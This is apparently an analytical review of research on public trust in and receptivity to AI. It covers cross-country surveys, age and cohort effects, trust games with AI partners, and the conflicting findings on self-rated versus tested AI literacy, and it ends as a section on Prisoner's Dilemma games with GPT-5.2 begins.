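Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries. The biggest drops were in Japan, from 43% to 21%, and Brazil, from 67% to 53%. In the United States, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 37% to 66%, while average willingness to rely on it fell from 4.2 to 3.9 on the seven-point scale.

Trust can fall over time even though people who use AI more also trust it more (a correlation of 0.48 in the 2024 data). People who are keen on AI may always use it more than others do, while news about errors, fakes and job losses lowers everyone's trust. Gillespie and colleagues think that experience with generative AI taught people about its limitations. That is plausible, but the repeated questions covered AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring, not generative AI. The researchers also did not follow the same people over time, so they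 cannot tell whether new users lost more trust than people who never started using AI.

The direction of the trend also depends on the question. In the Ipsos polls that Stanford HAI reports, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in Germany and 10 points in France. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and average agreement fell between 2022 and 2024, from 4.1 to 3.8 in Germany and from 4.1 to 3.7 in France. Opinion may have recovered in 2025, but respondents may also have been judging different uses of AI. Ipsos asked about products and services, which suggests things people choose to buy, while most respondents in the other survey were thinking of AI in hospitals and hiring or of AI in general.

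Neither series shows whether young people in particular have become less trusting. The published changes since 2022 are averages for all ages, and NORC asked about trust only once. It did ask twice, in August and November 2025, what AI would do to society. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to make society worse barely changed, from 53% to 52%, while views became more negative among people aged 30 to 44. These results don't rule out a large loss of trust among the young since 2022, because the two surveys were only three months apart and expecting harm to society is different from distrusting AI's answers. Personal use of AI among 18- to 29-year-olds rose from 54% in April to 73% in November.

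### Age or generation

NORC suggests that people aged 30 to 44, most of whom are Millennials, have low trust in AI because they are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst. This explanation attributes their low trust to experiences that a generation shares and carries through life, but the cause could equally be their age. People in their thirties and early forties often have young children and a mortgage, which may make the threat of losing a job to AI more frightening, and today's 20-year-olds may feel the same when they reach that age.

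A single survey cannot separate the two explanations, because

age = survey year − birth year.

Researchers cannot separate the effects of age and birth year using a survey from a single year, however large the sample, because people of the same age were born at about the same time. Everyone who was 40 in 2025, for example, was born in about 1985.

Repeating a survey can sometimes show whether a difference between age groups reflects their generation or their stage of life. Suppose low trust is concentrated among 40-year-olds in 2025, and pollsters ask the same question in 2035. If low trust is then concentrated among 50-year-olds, who were born in 1985, it looks like a feature of their generation. If it is still concentrated among 40-year-olds, who were born in 1995, it looks like a feature of that stage of life.

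A steady slope, such as trust that declines evenly from young to old, is harder to explain even with many surveys, because general opinion can also change from year to year. Consider two invented worlds:

- In the first, each additional year of age lowers a person's trust by one point. Nothing else matters.
- In the second, age has no effect. People born a year later trust AI one point more, and everyone's trust falls by one point each calendar year.

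If trust changes by −age in one hypothetical world and by birth year − survey year in another, both worlds produce identical results for every person in every survey, because the two quantities are equal. Researchers can choose between them only by using other knowledge, for instance that one of the three influences (age, birth year or survey year) must be small.

Neither ageing nor the arrival of a new generation can explain the fall in trust between 2022 and 2024, when willingness to rely on AI dropped by 9 points. A country's adult population hardly changes in two years, and the samples matched it in age both times. Something must have changed people's minds during that period, unless the two samples differed in a way the researchers did not measure.

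### Older adults in games with AI

Older people showed a smaller penalty for ChatGPT in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, and people over 40 sent more to robots and AI in the 2019 trust game. The 47-country survey would instead suggest that older people treat AI partners worse.

An older person may be unwilling to let AI read her medical records and still think it wrong to take advantage of a partner, whether human or AI. Dvorak and colleagues asked their participants how trustworthy they found AI, so their data could show whether older participants reported trusting it less but treated it more like a human.

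The other paid games with LLM partners described so far provide little evidence about age, because they mostly involved students and other young adults. Karpus and colleagues had an older sample in Japan (mean age 45.5 years, SD 10.5). If ages were normally distributed, about 3% of their players were over 65. They adjusted for age, but this does not show whether older and younger players reacted differently to AI.

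### Do national attitudes predict cooperation?

Comparing Japan and the United States is one way to test whether a country's survey answers predict how its people treat AI in games. The survey figures below come from Gillespie and colleagues, and the game results come from Karpus and colleagues, whose AI was not an LLM.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI, 2024 survey | 28% | 41% |
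| Willingness to rely on AI, 2022 (average, 1–7) | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Willingness to rely on AI, 2024 (average, 1–7) | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| First players who trusted the AI | 79% | 78% |
| Second players who expected the AI to cooperate | 70% | 83% |
| Second players who repaid the AI's trust | 56% | 34% |

Japanese second players repaid the AI's trust far more often than American ones, although the surveys suggested the opposite and fewer of the Japanese players had expected the AI to cooperate. First players in the two countries took the same risk on the AI. In the surveys, Japan had the second-lowest trust of all 47 countries, and Stanford HAI also lists it among the countries that agreed least with a range of statements about AI in 2025.

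Timing explains some of the mismatch. The Japanese games took place in the summer of 2021, and the American ones even earlier. The two countries were almost level when Gillespie's team first surveyed them in late 2022, and most of the present gap appeared later. The 2022 figures would have predicted roughly equal treatment of AI, which fits the first players' choices but not the second players'.

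The second players' choices match their feelings better than they match the survey results. After the game, Karpus and colleagues asked players how guilty, angry, happy, relieved, victorious and disappointed they felt. Americans who had taken advantage of a cooperative human felt bad about it, but those who had done the same to an AI did not. Japanese players felt much the same in both cases. Survey questions about trust measure whether people expect AI to do its job well and safely, while a second player has to decide whether she owes the AI anything in return.

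Earlier research on attitudes toward robots was mixed. Some studies suggested that people in Japan see robots as partners and are more inclined to think that robots have emotions, but a review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and South Korea view robots less positively than people in Western countries do. Based on these findings, Karpus and colleagues expected players in both countries to exploit AI, though perhaps less in Japan.

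A comparison of two countries cannot show whether survey attitudes predict the machine penalty across countries in general, since the two also differ in language, wages, religion and much else. A proper test would run the same paid game in perhaps 20 or 30 countries and compare the machine penalty in each with its survey results. Attitudes may better predict differences between people within one country, as they did in the British experiment by Dvorak and colleagues.

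## Self-rated familiarity and support for AI

In NORC's American polls, people who used AI more often also trusted it more. Frequency of use is only one measure of familiarity. Other researchers have counted people as familiar with AI if they had read about it in the news or said they were familiar with it. These measures can give different results.

### Support for self-driving cars, surgery and weapons

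*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed two representative surveys of 1,000 American adults each, conducted around the elections of November 2018 and November 2020. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so respondents who said they used AI were probably thinking of voice assistants or film recommendations.

Respondents imagined four technologies that worked with little or no human input: vehicles, surgery, weapons and defences against cyber attacks. They rated their support for each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). In 2020, the researchers also gave each respondent a familiarity score from 0 to 5, made up of:

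- one point for using AI at home and one for using it at work;
- one point for using AI to choose music or films, with Pandora and Netflix as examples;
- one point for each correct answer to two multiple-choice questions about machine learning.

The 2018 survey asked only about use at home and at work, so the results below come from 2020. The researchers use this single score for both familiarity and expertise, but it is a rough measure of either. Almost two thirds of respondents scored 0 or 1, and only 46 scored 4 or 5. Each quiz question had four possible answers, so someone who guessed both times had a 44% chance of at least one point (1 − 0.75²). The answers about use also depend on recognising AI, since a person who watches what Netflix suggests may answer "no" without realising that she is using it.

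The table shows how support differed with each characteristic when the others stayed the same. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

| Difference in support (scale of 1–4) | Vehicles | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, per point | +0.09* | +0.10* | +0.06* | −0.01 |
| Woman (compared with man) | −0.42* | −0.46* | −0.37* | −0.13 |
| Age, per 10 years | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.00 | +0.03 |
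| Education, per level (six levels) | +0.05* | +0.05* | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ride-share use, per step (five steps) | +0.19* | +0.09* | +0.09 | +0.15* |

People with higher familiarity scores were more supportive of every AI application except weapons. Horowitz and colleagues describe the differences between low and high familiarity as increases of 9%, 10% and 6%, but these figures match the increases in support for each additional point of familiarity (0.09, 0.10 and 0.06 scale points). Over the full familiarity range from 0 to 5, predicted support for self-driving vehicles rises by 0.47 points, slightly more than the gap between women and men. Horowitz and colleagues also call the effects of age very small, but predicted support for self-driving vehicles is 0.37 points lower for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old.

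When the researchers tested the parts of the score separately, reported use of AI predicted support for vehicles and surgery, but quiz results did not. The finding therefore applies to people who say they use AI, not to experts. On weapons, people who reported using AI at home or at work were slightly more supportive than others (p ≈ 0.08), while those who did better on the quiz were less supportive (p ≈ 0.01). These two differences roughly cancel out in the overall score.

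### Handing over the wheel

Of the 564 people who had never used a ride-share app like Uber before the pandemic, 42% supported self-driving cars, compared with more than 60% of those who had. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people who already let someone else drive find it easier to let a machine do it.

The figures for weapons cast doubt on this explanation. Frequent ride-share users also supported autonomous weapons more than others did, and by nearly as much, even though ride-sharing gives them no experience of handing over control of a weapon. They may be more open to new technology in general.

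Horowitz and colleagues also conclude that people are less willing to accept AI for tasks they already perform themselves, such as driving. The evidence is weak. People with a driving licence supported self-driving vehicles slightly less than the 123 people without one (2.37 against 2.52), but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had also predicted more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because patients already leave surgery to someone else. Support for surgery was higher in 2018 (2.48 against 2.35) but not in 2020 (2.37 against 2.41).

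Supporting a technology is also different from wanting to use it. In 2020, average support for self-driving vehicles was 2.41 on a four-point scale, while average willingness to ride in one was 2.19 on a similar scale.

### Relying on AI advice in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined what people did with an AI's advice instead of asking for their opinions. About 9,000 adults took part in 2022, roughly 1,000 each from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

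After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

The researchers measured familiarity, knowledge and experience separately. Familiarity meant having heard or read about AI, for example from friends or in the news. Knowledge was the score on two quiz questions, which only 25 people answered correctly. Experience combined programming with having used certain applications and recognised them as AI. The table shows how often people would change their answer after AI advice, according to the researchers' model.

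| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance on the AI therefore did not rise steadily with any of the measures. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They did not ask participants to rate their own understanding of AI, so this explanation remains a guess.

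The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. The researchers modelled reliance as a curve, using the combined score x, which can run from 0 to 1, and its square:

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of changed to unchanged answers. This curve peaks where x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people the model predicts only a rise. The 16% at the far end is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the published summary, 0.86, the formula gives about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background in AI.

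The model also partly determines the shape of the curve. Even if reliance rose and then levelled off, the squared term would be negative and the fitted curve would eventually turn down. The turning point is also uncertain, because the unadjusted rates peaked earlier, near the average score of 0.22.

Horowitz and Kahn tested the curve only in rounds with AI advice. People with a moderate background in AI may be more easily persuaded by any adviser, human or AI. The experiment also included a human adviser, so Horowitz and Kahn could check this with their own data.

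Women changed their answers more often than men, by 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 3.4 points after human advice. Each step up a six-level education scale raised the rate of changed answers by 0.7 points with AI advice and 0.5 with human advice. Age made little difference with either. In this large sample, women and more educated people seem to have been slightly more open to advice in general, not to AI advice in particular.

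The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked specifically at errors. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

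In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the others. The cadets also had more background in AI (an average score of 0.41, against 0.25). But that score did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers adjusted for being a cadet, so it probably does not explain the gap. Kahn and colleagues think military training might explain it, although the three years between the surveys and other differences between the groups could also have contributed. They modeled the effect of background as a straight line, so they could have missed an effect that rises and then falls as background increases.

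### Two surveys of self-rated familiarity

Two studies published in November 2025 asked people to rate their own familiarity with AI. *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari et al., 2025) surveyed 400 adults recruited online through academic and social contacts. Participants rated their familiarity from 1 to 5. They also used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate their confidence in AI's ability to make simple decisions, make complex decisions and recall information.

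Familiarity predicted the three confidence ratings better than age or gender did, though most of the variation remains unexplained. The researchers compared the predictors using Wilks' lambda, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor leaves unexplained. It was 0.81 for familiarity, 0.93 for age and 0.98 for gender, so familiarity accounted for about 19% of the variation, age for 7% or 8% and gender for 2%.

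Alruwaili and colleagues also trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict who would trust AI more than a human to drive a car. Its predictions depended most on familiarity (32.4%) and age (30.0%), followed by where people used AI, gender and frequency of use. These percentages measure how useful each answer was for the prediction, but not whether familiarity raises or lowers trust, or by how much.

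The program's accuracy is hard to believe. It classified 98.3% of 120 people correctly from only five fairly crude pieces of information about each. Of these 120, 96 did not trust AI more than a human, so predicting this for everyone would have been right 80% of the time. Near-perfect accuracy can arise when copies of the same responses end up in both the training and test data, but the published details do not show whether this happened.

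The age results are also less clear than the summary suggests. Confidence in AI's simple decisions differed strongly between age groups, but the difference was not significant when only two groups, younger and older, were compared (p = 0.32). Confidence may therefore have varied with age without steadily declining.

In March 2025, Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues surveyed 335 people recruited through university networks and their own contacts for *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (2025). The published questionnaire offers three answers on familiarity ("very", "somewhat" and "not familiar"), although the article elsewhere describes a five-point scale. To measure trust, they asked whether people would trust AI or a human more in five situations, such as choosing a medical treatment or planning delivery routes.

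| Predictor of trust in AI | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Confidence in AI's complex decisions | 0.34 |
| Familiarity with AI | 0.28 |
| Frequency of AI use | 0.22 |
| Confidence in AI's memory | 0.21 |
| Confidence in AI's simple decisions | 0.17 |

An effect of 0.28 means that people one standard deviation higher in familiarity scored 0.28 standard deviations higher in trust, with the other predictors held constant. Familiarity was the second-strongest predictor, after the question about complex decisions, but comparing the two is not very informative. The question about complex decisions gave medical diagnosis as an example, and one of the trust questions was about medical treatment, so answers to those two questions would be expected to correlate.

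In simpler tests, familiarity was significantly associated with confidence in simple decisions, complex decisions and mathematical problems. These associations were fairly weak, between 0.14 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The article's individual tests deserve caution because its reporting is inconsistent. The main table shows no significant associations with gender, but the text later mentions some, and the article gives two different p-values (0.014 and 0.005) for the link between age and confidence in AI's memory.

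The two surveys may not be independent. They share four authors and an ethics approval number, and their questions are very similar. Each had a pilot with 15 people and used Google Forms. Neither article mentions the other or says whether the same people took part. One article has a six-point confidence scale and the other a four-point scale, so the researchers may have run two separate surveys. Alasmari and colleagues published their survey responses, and the other survey's data are available on request, so someone could compare the two files. Until someone does, it is safer not to count the second result as a replication of the first.

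### Why ratings of familiarity and trust can rise together

Alruwaili and colleagues call familiarity the most influential factor "driving" trust, but acknowledge that their survey cannot establish cause. As in NORC's polls, trust may come before familiarity, or something else could raise both. For example, a software developer may be familiar with AI because of her job and confident in it because she likes technology, and she might have been just as confident without ever using it.

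The questionnaire can also create a link between familiarity and support. Some people tend to choose the high end of any scale, and others avoid it. In the survey by Alasmari and colleagues, people rated their confidence in AI soon after rating their familiarity with it. Someone who had just called themselves "very familiar" with AI might have felt odd saying they had no opinion of its abilities.

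A simple invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each person's rating of familiarity is the sum of her real familiarity and her habit of ticking high or low boxes, and that her rating of trust is the sum of her real trust and the same habit. Real familiarity, real trust and the habit are all unrelated to each other. If the habit accounts for 20% of the variance in each rating, then

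correlation between the ratings = shared variance / total variance = 0.20 / 1 = 0.20.

The ratings would be correlated at 0.20 even if familiarity had no effect on trust. That is a little below the 0.28 in the table above, though the two are not directly comparable because the 0.28 is adjusted for other answers. Nobody measured the habit in these surveys, so its real size is unknown. Asking about familiarity and trust on different occasions would reduce the problem.

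The way people tend to tick boxes in surveys is a less convincing explanation for the results of the 2020 American survey. Its familiarity score came from yes-or-no questions and a quiz, and people who scored higher did not support weapons more. If they had tended to approve of whatever the survey offered, they should have shown more support for weapons too. But people who like everyday technology may still have been more likely both to use AI and to support self-driving cars.

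Researchers can rule out such explanations by randomly assigning what people learn. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) did this in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, with 1,491 American adults in the spring of 2024. Half read short texts about advances in AI, such as an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and half read about other scientific advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. The gap was larger among women and older people.

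People were randomly assigned texts to read, so their earlier enthusiasm for AI cannot explain the overall difference. However, the experiment compared people who read about AI with people who read about something else, not with people who were asked about the same AI advance without having learned about it. It therefore shows that people respond to AI with more suspicion than to other science, but not whether becoming familiar with AI changes their trust in it.

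None of this research measured whether people would give something up to cooperate. People gave up nothing by supporting self-driving cars or expressing confidence in AI, and participants who followed advice about an aircraft were not helping a partner at their own expense. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where choices cost money, earlier use of ChatGPT made no significant difference to the penalty.

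## Tested knowledge of AI and the wish to use it

People who call themselves familiar with AI tend to report more confidence in it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured AI literacy by testing what people actually know about AI. They found that people with lower scores were generally more receptive to AI, meaning that they used it more or were more interested in having it do a task.

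In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

### What the tests ask

Tully and colleagues wrote one test of 25 questions and had two chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, write another of 17. These are some of the questions, slightly reworded:

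| Question | Correct answer | One of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| How do supervised machine learning algorithms learn? | From labelled data | By observing human behaviour |
| What is it called when a model makes a prediction from new data? | Inference | Training |
| Which of these does not use AI? | A basic calculator | A chatbot |
| Which of these is a bad way to protect your privacy online? | Keeping passwords in your phone's notes | Two-factor authentication |

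The longer test also covers payment-card security and American health privacy law, so it measures general digital knowledge as well as knowledge of AI. In one study, scores on the shorter test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. Test scores were almost uncorrelated with age or income, but men scored somewhat higher than women. Men also scored higher on a separate AI test described in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025).

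### Countries and individuals

Tully and colleagues first compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with an index of AI talent, which combines indicators such as AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity with an Ipsos poll from late 2021, averaging agreement with four statements, including one that AI products make life easier. Agreement ranged from 37% to 80%. A doubling of the talent score was associated with agreement about 6 points lower, or 3.6 points lower after adjusting for the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

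The talent index mostly covers specialists, not the general public that the poll surveyed. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. Even if that public is sceptical, its better-informed members may be the keenest to use AI. Studies of individuals are therefore more relevant here.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer | Correlation |
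|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans, representative sample | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agree with four statements about AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
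| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

The correlations are calculated from the published t-values, using r = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom). All are negative, but their size varies a lot. In Study 4, people with ten more correct answers scored about one point lower, on average, on the seven-point scale. In Study 5, which used the same four statements as the Ipsos poll, test scores explained only about half a percent of the variation. Knowledge is therefore a very weak predictor of how people feel about AI products in general.

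Wanting to use AI also differs from trusting its abilities. In Study 5, people with lower scores thought AI was less capable and feared it more, yet were slightly more interested in using it. In a smaller follow-up to Study 6, they also thought it was less ethical to give the tasks to AI.

### The explanation by perceived magic

Tully and colleagues explain the link in four steps:

1. AI does something that people associate with a human quality, such as telling a joke.
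2. Someone who knows how AI works realises that it can do this by finding patterns in jokes people liked. Someone who knows less may conclude that it has a sense of humour.
3. To the second person, the joke seems like a magic trick and inspires awe.
4. Her awe makes her want to use AI more.

Longoni gave the joke example in a 2025 interview, The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call*, where she also called the research "purely descriptive". The researchers measured perceived magic by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people with lower test scores agreed more.

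The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between test scores and receptivity could be explained by perceived magic. This method multiplies two numbers. The first, a, is the change in perceived magic with each additional correct answer. The second, b, is the change in receptivity with each additional point of perceived magic, among people with the same test score. The product, a × b, is called the indirect effect.

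In Study 4, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect through perceived magic ran from −0.03 to −0.01. The whole link was −0.10, so perceived magic accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of it. Study 5 added awe as a further step, and the interval ran from −0.05 to −0.02. The whole link was much smaller in that study, so magic and awe could account for all of it.

### Why mediation does not prove the causal chain

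b is only a correlation, because the researchers did not manipulate how magical each participant found AI. Suppose a love of gadgets makes people both call AI magical and want to use it, while perceived magic itself has no effect. Then b will still be positive, and if people with low scores also find AI more magical, a × b will be negative, as it was in these studies. The causation could also run backwards, since people who enjoy using AI may describe it in more glowing terms. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove either problem.

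Tully and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in an additional experiment with 1,032 Americans. They described AI-generated music as magical and awe-inspiring to some participants and as practical and efficient to others, then asked how likely they were to have AI write a birthday song for a friend. If a sense of magic attracts people who know little about AI, the negative correlation between AI knowledge and likelihood of use should have been stronger after the magical description. It was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the other, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

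The magical description did not make people noticeably keener on AI overall either (p = 0.85). This experiment does not support the explanation, although both descriptions were flattering and a few sentences may not have changed how magical anyone found AI.

### Tasks where the link weakens or reverses

Stronger evidence comes from comparing tasks. In Study 6, the link was weaker for tasks that people considered less dependent on human qualities. The 26 tasks differed in many other ways, so Study 7 used ten pairs of tasks from the same fields:

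| Field | Task thought to need human qualities | Task thought to need them less |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Create a fusion dish that represents a culture | Scale up a recipe for a large group |
| News | Write an opinion piece | Check facts and sources |
| Healthcare | Counsel a dying patient | Analyse test results |

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,006 participants to rate one of two kinds of task. For tasks thought to need human qualities, each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale. For the other tasks, it was associated with a 0.08-point higher preference. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant (p < 0.001). More knowledge of AI therefore does not always go with less receptivity to it.

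This pattern fits the magic explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people who know more about AI may have a better idea of what it does well, and so prefer it for calculations but not for comforting the dying. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower scores do not generally consider AI more capable. But that finding is an average over many tasks, so these people may still misjudge which tasks suit AI. Study 7 cannot separate the two explanations because it did not measure perceived magic.

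Careless answers could also contribute to this pattern. The average participant's preference for AI was 1.17 points lower for the "human" tasks. The published slopes imply a gap of about 1.7 points among people one standard deviation above the average test score and 0.6 points among those one below it. They imply no gap at a score of about 4 out of 17, which is what someone would get by guessing. People who click without reading would score about that and would rate both kinds of task the same. Participants had to pass two attention checks, but some may have stopped paying attention later.

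### The 2026 reanalysis of Study 3

Of the seven studies, only Study 3 measured past use of real AI tools. Participants reported how often they had used writing assistants, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps in the previous six months, from "never" to "weekly". Tully and colleagues averaged the five answers.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the public data and found the same negative link overall. About two thirds of participants had used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT, but for each of the other tools, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it. Inouzhe Valdes therefore analysed writing assistants separately.

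| Link between test score and use | Writing assistants | Other four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for demographics (401 people) | −0.090 (p = 0.387) | −0.377 (p < 0.001) |
| With the original study's adjustments (379 people) | −0.290 (p = 0.010) | −0.502 (p < 0.001) |

These coefficients are changes in log-odds for each one-standard-deviation increase in test score (about 2.3 correct answers). For the other tools, −0.377 means that the odds of reporting more frequent use were about 31% lower (e^−0.377 = 0.69). For writing assistants, −0.090 means they were about 9% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 25% lower to 12% higher.

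Both analyses adjusted for gender, general knowledge and desire for independence. The first also adjusted for age and income, and the second for technology readiness, which is how inclined people are to adopt new technology. People who scored higher on AI knowledge also tended to be readier to adopt technology, which may have raised their use of ChatGPT and hidden part of the negative link between knowledge and use. Adjusting for readiness makes sense for testing whether knowledge affects use among people equally open to technology. It makes less sense if the aim is to predict who uses ChatGPT, or if knowledge itself makes people more open to technology.

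A rough test of whether the link differs between writing assistants and the other tools gives a p-value of about 0.02 with the demographic adjustments and 0.10 with the original ones. These values are approximate because the test treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave five. The evidence that writing assistants are a special case is therefore moderate at best. Inouzhe Valdes, who decided on the split after the original results were known, also warns against concluding that knowledge makes no difference to the use of writing assistants.

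Careless answers could also explain part of this link. Suppose that 8 of the 401 participants clicked at random. They would score about 4 on the test, compared with an average of 12.5, and report an average use of 3, compared with about 1.8 for everyone. This would create a link of about −0.04 per correct answer, more than a third of the one reported. Random answers would also distort the results more for the four tools that most participants had not used than for writing assistants, where real answers are spread across the whole scale. Only four people failed the attention check at the start, but the data are public, so anyone could test whether the link remains without the lowest scorers.

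Study 3 therefore supports a narrower claim. People who knew less about AI reported trying more of the less common AI tools, but the result for ChatGPT and similar tools depends on the adjustments. The reanalysis does not affect the other studies, including Study 2, where students with lower scores were more willing to use a chatbot for assignments. Tully and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

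Research elsewhere has found links in the opposite direction. Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, describe a survey of more than 4,000 people in seven countries. Those who used generative AI to look up science knew more about AI and trusted it more. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* cites a survey in several Arab countries that linked greater tested knowledge to greater willingness to use medical AI.

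### Why self-rated and tested knowledge give different results

Someone who feels knowledgeable about AI may not do well on a test. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that measured both self-rated and tested knowledge in a total of 2,765 people. The correlation between the two was only 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so there may be no link. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might give different results.

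Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found a similar mismatch among 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Some teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". In one test question, they had to identify brainstorming as the classroom task that suits a chatbot's high "temperature" setting, which makes its answers more varied.

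An invented example shows how the two measures can then point in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people fall equally into four groups, with these average levels of interest in AI on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Low test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|
| Feels familiar with AI | 5 | 4 |
| Does not feel familiar | 4 | 3 |

People who feel familiar with AI have an average interest of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for everyone else. People with high test scores average 3.5, compared with 4.5 for those with low scores. Self-rated familiarity therefore goes with more interest, and tested knowledge with less. If feeling familiar and scoring high always went together, only the top-right and bottom-left groups would exist. Both groups average 4, so neither measure would show a link with interest.

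People who like AI may use it more and become more confident, which would explain why feeling familiar with it goes with positive attitudes. *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) suggests this explanation for its own self-rating questionnaire. Researchers sometimes treat such self-ratings as knowledge. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 between "literacy" and attitudes among nursing students and describes them as a link between knowledge and a positive disposition, although the questionnaire behind those figures asks people to rate themselves.

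The studies also measured different outcomes. The surveys of self-rated familiarity mostly asked whether people had confidence in AI's decisions or would trust it over a human, while Tully and colleagues mostly asked whether people wanted to use it. Their results on AI's capability agree with the familiarity surveys, since people who knew more rated AI as more capable. But other kinds of knowledge may reduce trust. *Measuring Different Types and Domains of AI Knowledge* surveyed 800 Israeli adults and linked trust in generative AI to knowledge of AI's role in society and of how reliable its claims are. According to Verí, people who knew more about these things trusted generative AI less.

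Tully and colleagues did not ask people to rate their own knowledge, so their data cannot show whether the less knowledgeable participants were also more confident. They also did not change what anyone knew. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tried to do so by randomly assigning people to either a control group or an interactive tutorial in which they played an LLM in training. Afterwards, the tutorial group reported higher AI literacy than the control group, but trust in AI fell in both groups. The researchers think this may be because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations. The fall therefore cannot be attributed to what only the tutorial taught.

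### Wanting to use AI and cooperating with it

Receptivity to AI is different from cooperation with it. Someone who has ChatGPT write a poem gets a poem and gives up nothing for anyone else, whereas cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma would mean giving up a higher payoff. The same person might be happy to let ChatGPT play for her and still defect against someone else's ChatGPT.

If people who know less about AI find it more magical, they might treat it better because they are more likely to credit it with feelings, or they might just as well see it as a wonderful tool and feel no obligation towards it. Tully and colleagues tested neither idea. In the interview, Longoni described separate research in which people considered it less wrong to steal from an AI than from a person, but she did not say whether this depended on how much they knew about AI.

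## Experience gained while playing with an AI partner

The quizzes and surveys described so far measure what people know or feel about AI in general. But people also learn from playing with a particular AI partner. Within a few rounds, someone who has never used ChatGPT can learn whether the partner keeps its promises when money is at stake, which even a daily user may not know beforehand. Researchers can use repeated games to test whether cooperation changes with this experience.

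### Seven games with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, either with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, or with another person. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so players could expect five rounds per game. Each person played seven games, 30 rounds in all. GPT-5.2 began every game with no memory of the earlier ones.

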